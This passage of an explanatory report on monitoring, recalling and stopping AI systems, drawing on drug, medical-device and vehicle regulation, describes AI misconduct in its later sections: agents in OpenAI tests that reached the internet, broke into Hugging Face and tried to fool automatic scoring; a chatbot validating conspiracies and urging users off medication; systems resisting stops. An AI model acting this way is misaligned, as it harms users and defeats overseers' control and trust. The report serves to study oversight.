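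AI systems can also be repaired much faster than drugs. After a drug's withdrawal, pharmacies still have to clear their shelves, and patients may have boxes at home. A provider that runs an agent on its own servers can change it for everyone within minutes. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led ChatGPT to validate conspiracy theories and encourage users to stop taking their medication. Users complained online, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week after releasing it, whereas corrections to medicines take years.

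The reversal was possible because OpenAI controlled the only copies. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it this way. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that such a model may run on the private hardware of many small users, which makes even basic data on its use hard to collect.

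### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug's active ingredient stays the same while it is on sale, so a report from 2015 is still evidence about a pill made in 2025. The median time to a new drug's first safety event was 4.2 years, and a provider that updates its agent every two weeks would release more than 100 versions in that time. Pooling the data from all the versions may hide a fault that exists in only one of them, but an analyst who studies each version separately may have too few cases. A heavily used agent produces evidence much faster than a drug does, which partly makes up for this, though less so for rare faults.

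Doctors also have an agreed vocabulary for harm. When 20 of them report liver failure, their reports all get the same code from a medical dictionary, so a computer can count them. People can dispute a diagnosis, but they mostly agree that liver failure is bad. No comparable dictionary covers everything an AI agent might do wrong. One employer may describe a case as discrimination, another as a software bug, and a third may think the agent made the right decision.

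Drugs can interact, as agents do. EMA's guideline allows analysts to include the other medicines a patient was taking, and a doctor can usually list them. The recruitment provider has no such list of the agents that applicants use. Those agents may also adapt to the provider's agent, so the interaction can change even when neither provider has changed its product.

People attack AI systems on purpose, which is probably the hardest difference from drugs to deal with. If a drug has harmed one patient in 10,000 so far, that rate is a reasonable guide to next year. But an AI refund agent may handle a million requests without a single fraudulent payment and then, with little warning from its past record, lose money all day because a thief has found a message that tricks it. Once the provider blocks that message, the thief can try another, so a repair may not last. Public reports can also do harm.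 Unlike a warning about liver failure, a precise description of a security flaw helps thieves as well as the people it is meant to protect. Stein and colleagues list this risk among the obstacles to monitoring AI and call for carefully coordinated ways of sharing information.

Pharmacovigilance also works on products that have already passed a demanding test. The regulator has seen the trial results and can refuse approval, so the most obviously dangerous drugs never reach the pharmacy. Most high-risk AI systems will need only the provider's own assessment, and other agents won't need even that. Experience with medicines therefore can't show how well monitoring would work without a strict check beforehand, when there would be more faults to find, many of which testing could have caught.

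Finally, even the quickest procedures for medicines take about a day, which is fast enough for a daily drug but too slow for a program like Knight Capital's.

### Adverse event reporting for AI

Several groups have nonetheless proposed something like the drug system for AI. The most prominent proposal is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request. It recommends a government-run system in which AI model developers must report harmful events and users may. Agencies with relevant expertise would receive the reports and act under the laws they already enforce, so a complaint about a medical chatbot could go to a health regulator.

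Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators would learn about harms they hadn't thought of, and that companies would bear costs only when something went wrong. But they also recommend starting with a narrowly defined set of harms, because broad criteria have overwhelmed some earlier systems with useless reports. These aims conflict, because a regulator that asks only about listed harms will probably not hear about a new kind. The report proposes reviewing the list regularly, which is sensible, but the first cases of an unexpected harm may still go uncounted. Medicines avoid much of this problem because companies must report any serious, unexpected reaction.

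The cost to the government may also be substantial. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. They acknowledge that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. They suggest giving people reasons to report, such as the confidentiality that US aviation offers to those who disclose safety problems. California's SB 53 later adopted part of the idea by letting both developers and the public report critical safety incidents, but it covers only a few catastrophic kinds of harm.

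Dai and colleagues object that existing public databases of AI incidents mostly gather news stories about any AI system, so they can show roughly how often the press covers a type of harm, but not how a particular product behaves. They propose something closer to drug safety monitoring. People affected by one specific system would report their experiences, an administrator would look for patterns, and certain patterns would lead to action. In one example, a hospital collects reports on an AI tool that writes up doctors' consultations. A doctor who corrects a single wrong dose may consider it unimportant, but many such reports could reveal that the tool makes errors when patients have to take their medicine on a schedule.

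They treat the GPT-4o case as both a success and a warning. The fault was widespread and often funny, so people shared it. A dull fault that affected only a few users might never have attracted attention. A formal reporting system would help those users if they knew something had gone wrong, but most applicants whom the recruitment agent unfairly rejected would not know.

Stein and colleagues propose a more promising approach to such hidden harms, which is to link incident reports with data on the use and effects of AI systems. Usage data would show how many people were exposed, which drug reports do not. But collecting it raises problems of privacy, commercial secrecy and cost, and they warn that monitoring can be poor when the industry pays for it without the right incentives. They also cite evidence that transport accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths only in high-income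 countries. Like the uneven withdrawal of dangerous drugs, this suggests that collecting reports helps mainly where an authority has the staff and power to act on them.

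## What do recalls of medical software and automated vehicles show?

Makers of medical software and automated vehicles, unlike drug makers, can fix a product after they sell it by changing its code, so a recall is often a software update and the customer returns nothing. Manufacturers must also report failures to a regulator. The two industries are therefore the closest working examples of what the AI Act will require of providers.

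Medical software and automated vehicles face lighter checks before release than medicines do. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, including automated ones. Most medical AI reaches the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, researchers have tested only three of the AI devices on the US market for their effect on patients' health.

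### Reporting faults in medical devices

Device vigilance means reporting incidents that involve medical devices and correcting the devices. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously ill, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. The AI Act's deadlines follow the same pattern, but the device rules also cover incidents that might have led to death or serious harm. If a program calculates a fatal dose and a nurse cancels it, the manufacturer may have to report the error under the device rules, but not under the AI Act, which doesn't cover near misses. Device manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents.

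A manufacturer that corrects a device already in use must send users a field safety notice explaining the problem and what to do about it. It must also keep collecting clinical data after release, although *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* notes that the rules are flexible about how much. In practice, surveillance focuses on malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and rarely includes checks on whether a program has become less accurate.

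In the US, a medical device manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would probably cause either if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 such reports to a set of 823 AI devices. A machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter that works with an app accounted for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their breakdown by product type, the top four types account for only 82%. Either way, most of the devices had few reports or none. They may have been very safe, or their faults may have gone unreported. The two products with the most reports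 may have had the most diligent manufacturers.

Many reports were also incomplete. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had sent them, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. In the only two reports classified as deaths, the patients' families did not blame the device.

The bigger problem is that the reporting form is designed for visible failures. If a hospital buys new X-ray machines, a program that looks for pneumonia may miss more cases because the images are slightly different. The program would still run normally, and each missed case would look like an ordinary mistake that any such program makes. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's idea of a malfunction does not fit faults like this, or programs that perform well overall but badly for one ethnic group.

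### Where the 9% figure comes from

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. It cites a review by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), whose preprint is titled *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*. The reviewers read the public FDA summaries of 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that 62 of the summaries (9%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

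The 9% is therefore a share of documents, and it does not establish that 91% of devices have no monitoring plan. A company can monitor its device carefully without describing this in a summary of the evidence for authorisation, and it has to report serious incidents whatever the summary contains. The review does support the claim that outsiders usually can't tell from the public file whether anyone is studying how a device performs in use.

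Dolin and colleagues have a stronger argument that does not depend on this number. They describe current monitoring as manual and sporadic, and point out that a good average can hide a decline for one group of patients. They would instead have companies run a formal test for a fall in performance:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the device's accuracy before release, M₁ is its accuracy now, and τ is the largest fall that doctors consider acceptable. Suppose the pneumonia program was 92% accurate at release, its accuracy in a recent sample is 85%, and τ is five percentage points. The seven-point fall exceeds the limit, but in a sample of 100 scans it could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need roughly 800 scans to be reasonably confident that the true fall exceeds five points. It would also need a confirmed diagnosis for each scan, which may arrive weeks later or never. Dolin and colleagues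 regard this shortage of confirmed answers as one of the main unsolved problems.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software that could improve every month. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a range of later updates together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test each one, and their likely benefits and risks.

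For example, the maker of the pneumonia program might plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines. The maker could promise to test every new version on 1,000 scans that were not used to train it, and to release a version only if it misses no more cases than the previous one. Under the plan, a version that passes can go to every hospital without another application.

*Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* describes how the FDA's 2021 action plan for medical AI combined these plans with real-world performance monitoring by manufacturers. The combination makes sense because a company that can update quickly also needs to know quickly whether an update has made things worse. Most companies have not used the option yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the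 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

The plans cover only changes that the company foresaw, so they are more useful for improvements than for emergencies. After an unexpected fault, the manufacturer can usually restore the device to its authorised specification without a new application, but a redesign may require one. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. An agent's provider would find it harder to write the test, because 1,000 scans represent a radiologist's work much better than any 1,000 tasks represent what an agent might do.

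### How often companies recall AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Problems emerged much faster than with medicines. This may mean that monitoring works quickly, or that the FDA cleared devices with faults that a proper trial would have found. Lee and colleagues favour the second explanation. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company and other factors.

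The recalls also took a long time to finish. When the study ended, 108 were still open, 20 of them for more than three years. The FDA closes a recall only once it is satisfied that the company has done enough, so an open recall does not necessarily mean that the fault is still in use everywhere. Even so, the open recalls suggest that a software recall can take years when the devices are in hospitals that the manufacturer doesn't control.

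*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. Recalls were more common for devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%), so some recalls may have had little to do with AI.

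Ren and colleagues also searched for adverse event reports in the US and field safety notices in 18 European countries. They found 179 notices about 39 of the devices. Companies had recalled half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. Some reports may have used a different product name. But manufacturers probably found many of these faults in other ways, such as through their own tests or a call from a hospital, and an authority that waited for formal reports would have missed those faults.

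AI-enabled medical devices have a lower overall recall rate than comparable devices without AI, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. This is weak evidence of safety, because a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a recall. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so some repairs are missing from the count.

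### Crash reports for automated vehicles

A car crash is much easier to notice than a missed diagnosis. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and cover both driverless cars and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

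A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflates. For driverless systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies report most other crashes of driverless systems monthly. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so handing control back to the driver one second before impact doesn't exempt a company from reporting.

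As with drug reactions, the company must report even if it has not verified what happened or whether its product caused it. Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes to NHTSA. The agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to call the agency directly after a notable crash. NHTSA therefore concluded that a five-day deadline would serve its investigations just as well.

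### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull over, as it would after an ordinary crash. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again, with her underneath.

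The safest action in this crash was to stay still, although after most crashes it is safer to leave the lane than to block it. Engineers who must design "a halt in a safe state" under Article 14 of the AI Act will face the same difficulty, because the safe action depends on facts that the system may get wrong.

Cruise met the one-day reporting deadline, but its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which its staff already knew about. Cruise also met with officials and showed them a video of the crash. According to a law firm the company later hired, a poor internet connection interrupted the video at some of these meetings, and the employees present did not mention the dragging.

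California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The DMV considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. Like the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, the suspension halted every vehicle with the fault, but only after people had been hurt.

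On 7 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated the software so that a car would stay still after a crash like this one. It estimated that the old software could lead to a similar crash with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare would probably not appear in test drives, so monitoring after release was a realistic way to find it. Cruise had repaired every car 36 days after the first known case, far sooner than most dangerous medicines leave the market.

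None of this helped the woman dragged under the taxi. The dragging lasted only seconds, which was too short for a remote employee to understand the situation and stop the car. Only different software could have protected her, and Cruise wrote that software in response to the accident. It is also unclear how well the repair worked, because Cruise never restarted its driverless service and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

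The penalties came later and were mostly for the reports. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, in an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. NHTSA could investigate the real fault only because it eventually obtained the full video. An AI agent's provider holds the logs, so it will also be able to leave the most important fact out of its reports.

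### Waymo and the school buses

A company can update a fleet in days without fixing the problem. In September 2025, a bystander filmed a driverless Waymo taxi passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November, about eight weeks after the video, and filed the formal recall in December.

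On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the repair had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the software update, so the update clearly didn't stop taxis from passing school buses. The cars had been running it for almost a year when the inquiry opened, so the rate of incidents may still have fallen. People may also have reported more incidents once the problem was in the news. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

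The crash reporting order helped little here because there had been no crash. NHTSA learned of the fault from the news, and its investigation then documented cases in Austin as well. The incident in the news was a near miss, in which a car passed a school bus without hitting a child, and it became public because it happened in daylight in front of witnesses.

Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. In June 2026, it recalled almost 4,000 taxis after several had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix. Their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps (ABC7, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). It was the company's fourth recall in 28 months (WFTV, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue*, 2026). In November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 because taxis had entered closed freeway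 lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). It issued a second recall that day because taxis did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

This time Waymo had no repair ready for the closed lanes. Days earlier, the California DMV had barred its taxis from the state's freeways, as The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes. The ban works as a pre-set limit that keeps the taxis away from places where the fault is dangerous while Waymo's engineers work on it. Passengers can still use the taxis on city streets. An authority could limit an AI agent similarly, for instance by barring it from making payments but letting it answer questions.

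### Brakes, remote staff and safety drivers

Besides being subject to recalls, automated cars brake automatically for obstacles, can pull over when something goes wrong, and can ask remote staff for advice. The Cruise taxi's automatic braking reduced its speed before it hit the pedestrian. Ordinary cars increasingly brake automatically too, although NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a later US deadline for making this compulsory. The safety record of automated cars therefore can't show how well reports and repairs would work without these protections.

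Some companies also keep a person in the driver's seat. NHTSA identified 16 crashes of cars using Avride's software, and a safety monitor was on board in every one, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to brake for slow ones. The agency opened its investigation on 6 May 2026, and Avride was due to finish updating all 223 cars by 31 August, 117 days later.

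Each of the 16 monitors could have taken over, but none prevented the crash. Monitors may have prevented other crashes, but companies don't have to report the occasions when a monitor braked in time. Without those records, NHTSA can't compare how many crashes the monitors prevented with how many the update will prevent.

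## In recorded AI incidents, what halted the system?

Successful stops leave little evidence, both in cars with safety monitors and in most AI systems. Perez has nevertheless tried to count how often something halts a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms run by a non-profit. In four out of five incidents, nothing halted the system. When something did, it was usually a decision by a company, agency or court, and rarely a switch inside the system.

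### How Perez classified the incidents

In May 2026, the database held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez set 80 aside to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. For every incident, each model received a summary and up to eight reports, but not the other model's answers.

For each incident, the models labeled whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything), and whether something else could have stopped it. If a stop was possible in principle but nobody could carry it out, they also labeled whether legal authority or technology was missing. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

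Perez fixed these questions and definitions before the models started. Where the models disagreed, Perez decided the case personally or applied written rules, the last of which was to choose the answer less favourable to the study's argument. Perez wrote the rules after looking at disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but registered them before resolving the full set.

### What stopped 241 systems

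Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into and bruised a small child, then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days. Perez still counts the incident as "no stop" because the harm was already over.

In the other 241 incidents, Perez found five kinds of stop:

- In 76, a company withdrew or suspended its own system. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began to produce racist posts.
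- In 58, a government agency or other executive body ordered the stop. California suspended the company Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021, as it later did with Cruise.
- In 41, a court did so. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.
- In 34, a platform or infrastructure provider cut the system off.
- In 32, a technical mechanism inside the system cut it off in real time.

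Only the last of these groups, which makes up 13% of the stops, comes close to the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act. Many of the others look more like corrective action. For example, Uber suspended its tests of automated cars in 2018 after one of them killed a pedestrian. Perez counts this as a stop, although it protected only people the cars might have hit later. The study therefore provides at least as much evidence about withdrawals after a harm as about live intervention.

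It is also unclear why Uber's suspension counts as a stop and the mall's does not, since both took machines out of use after an accident. If Perez had defined a stop differently, the 80% might have been noticeably lower.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The most consequential official stop in the database was the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and March 2019. China grounded the model on 11 March, and the European regulator followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the last of the main regulators to act, on 13 March. Its order took effect immediately and let aircraft already in the air fly only to their next planned landing.

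The FAA grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, acting on preliminary evidence before the cause was established. The order probably prevented further deaths while investigators worked. But regulators had let the aircraft fly after the first crash, so the power to ground every aircraft at once did not protect the passengers killed in the second. Using that power required someone to decide that the evidence was strong enough, which was also the difficulty with Vioxx.

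The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA set no end date and lifted it in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Returning to service required a software change, new pilot training and recertification. The grounding gave Boeing and the regulators time for the repair and gave Boeing a strong reason to complete it.

Regulators sometimes have a system corrected without halting it. When the US road safety regulator recalled about 2 million Teslas in 2023 over a steering feature, the company sent out a software update and every car stayed on the road. This was far less disruptive than withdrawing the cars, but drivers kept using the old software until the update reached them.

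### Was authority missing, or technology?

Perez classified all 972 unstopped incidents as stoppable, at least in principle. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent.

In 506 of those 632 cases, the missing element was authority, and in the other 126 it was technology. Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics had documented its errors and racial bias, and switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. The technology was missing in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. Preventing the crash would have required a detection system that did not yet exist.

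The totals hide a sharp difference between kinds of harm and kinds of system:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| System is not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| System assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| System is an agent | 5 | 30 |

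For physical harm and for agents, the obstacle was usually technical. A law that only gave someone the authority to stop an agent would have helped in five of these 35 cases. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and describes it as exploratory, and it rests on few cases. Perez counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agents, and they account for 23 of the 30 technical gaps. Only six involved software agents, which might issue refunds or delete a database.

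The database has 120 incidents involving agents, and Perez's percentages imply that 38 of them ended in a stop. The table covers another 35. In the remaining 47, someone could have stopped the agent but did not, as at Knight Capital. An unused stop was therefore more common among agents than missing technology or missing authority. The count of 47 may be too high, because the two models often disagreed about whether a stop was available, and Perez's rules counted one as available in doubtful cases. But it suggests that building stop buttons would solve only part of the problem.

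The large total for missing authority deserves more caution. Perez's rules automatically classify fake videos and similar AI-generated content on platforms as cases of missing authority, on the ground that the main thing missing is a legal duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 missing-authority cases. Without those cases, missing authority would still lead missing technology, but only by 175 to 126. Fake videos also have little to do with stopping an agent, because halting the program that made a video does not remove copies already posted.

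### Do agents get stopped more often?

Something stopped the system in 18% of incidents with ordinary AI tools, 23% of those with systems that assist a human decision and 32% of those with agents. The difference remained after Perez allowed for the type of harm. Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines or that the machines may be more dangerous, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A third possible explanation is that many of the agents were vehicles, which transport regulators already had the power to suspend. If that explains the difference, the higher rate would not apply to software agents, which have no such regulator. The models also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it.

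Perez found only two cases out of 1,213 in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting remarks about South Africa into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither case is much like the experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. But half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when companies used few agents, so the database can't show how often today's agents resist.

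### What the 80% leaves out

Perez counts a later patch, an internal review or a lawsuit as "no stop". If a recruitment agent unfairly rejected an applicant and its provider repaired the fault for every employer a week later, the case could still be one of the 972 incidents, even though the repair protected thousands of other people. The 80% therefore does not measure how often companies corrected their systems. The study also cannot show whether correction works better than stopping, because that would require data on how often the same fault caused harm again.

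Quick stops are missing for a different reason. If a clerk halts a refund agent after its second wrong payment, journalists are unlikely to report it, so the incident will probably never enter the database. Near harms qualify, but the database does not label them, so nobody knows how many it contains. Failures to stop a system may be more likely to make the news than successful stops, so the true share of harmful episodes that someone stops could be far higher than 20%.

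Agreement between the two models was moderate. They gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, 80% on what stopped the system and 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

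The main result does not depend on how Perez settled the disagreements. Nothing stopped the system in 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically. If Perez had resolved the doubtful cases the other way, the overall figure would have risen from 80% to about 86%. Mistakes that both models made are harder to rule out. Perez checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the answer in five.

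### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two episodes in the summer of 2026 came after Perez copied the database, and the companies involved have described them in detail. In the first, Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models it had released three days earlier. The company disabled both models for everyone, and Perez cites an Axios report that it had 90 minutes to do so. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

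The stop required no new technology, because Anthropic controlled access to the models and could disable them as soon as an authority told it to. But it was crude. By Anthropic's account, it affected a product available to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had nothing to do with the reported problem.

It is unclear how much harm the order prevented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that they could do the same. If that is right, an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published the order or its evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

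Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. The 737 MAX returned to service in a similar way, but the FAA published what every aircraft needed before it could fly again, while Anthropic had to work out with the government what would be enough.

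### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The second episode began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on its own computers. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but its staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. On 5 July, after a further alert, OpenAI took an affected internal service offline and revoked the agents' access to it. It resumed such tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the open internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

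Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, revealed the break-in by connecting several signals. Staff then closed the security flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced this on 16 July, when the company still did not know whose agents were responsible. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company also announced faster alerts so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

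Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own systems. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. OpenAI's tests were still running on 19 July, when agents gained further access inside its network and set off another alert. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

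Tracing the agents took seven days from the end of the intrusion and four from Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI stopped the tests during its investigation. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July. A company needs to know where all its agents are running before it can stop them, and in this case even the developer did not.

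In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity but also wrote, without giving dates, that its own security team had discovered it internally. A week later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that nobody outside the company knew exactly when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible. The August report supplied the timing, placing OpenAI's alert three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

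*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked on it at OpenAI's offices for six days. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive for fooling the scoring. Finding this out took six weeks and access to the agents' records, and nobody could have done it while the attack was under way.

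The review covered only events up to 13 July, so it did not examine the week OpenAI took to discover its own role. OpenAI's report covers that week but omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI has since looked for similar cases. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated through September, describes the break-in as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company said in November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. OpenAI has also introduced faster ways to detect and stop unsafe tests. Much of its correction after the break-in therefore went into its ability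 to intervene during future incidents.

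## Can agents' actions be logged and analysed well enough to find faults?

OpenAI took a week to trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. Post-market duties depend on discoveries like this, because a provider can't correct a fault that nobody has found. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail. This gives agents one advantage over people, but the records are useful only if they contain the right details and someone examines them.

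### What a log should contain

For each action, a useful log records the agent, its software version and its principal, meaning the person or company it acts for. It also records the instruction the agent was following, the tool it called, the permission that allowed the call, the data it read or changed, and the result.

The exact values in a log matter too, because an entry that reads "refund issued" doesn't show that the money went to the wrong account. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard lists seven minimum fields for recording an agent's actions, but that these leave out details such as the recipient.

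An investigator also needs to know which log entries belong together. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) presents a sample entry that links a tool call to a session, a plan and the credential that allowed it. With such entries, an investigator could find, for instance, every call that an agent made with one credential after its plan changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record reasoning traces as well, which are the text a model produces while working out what to do, including plans it rejects.

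Few people need to see everything that is logged. Under the scheme in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an auditor would see software versions and credentials, while a rejected job applicant would see only the actions that concerned her, the basis for them, the company responsible and how to seek a remedy.

### Five normal steps

Someone who reads a log one line at a time can miss a harm even if the log is complete. In this invented example, a thief who knows a customer's order number contacts version 3.2 of a retailer's refund agent through the retailer's website.

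| Time | Instruction | Tool call and data touched | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Find order 4417 | Read the order | Read orders | Found |
| 09:15 | Change the contact email | Edit the customer's account | Edit contact details | Changed |
| 09:17 | Confirm the customer's identity | Send a code to the contact email | Send messages | Correct code entered |
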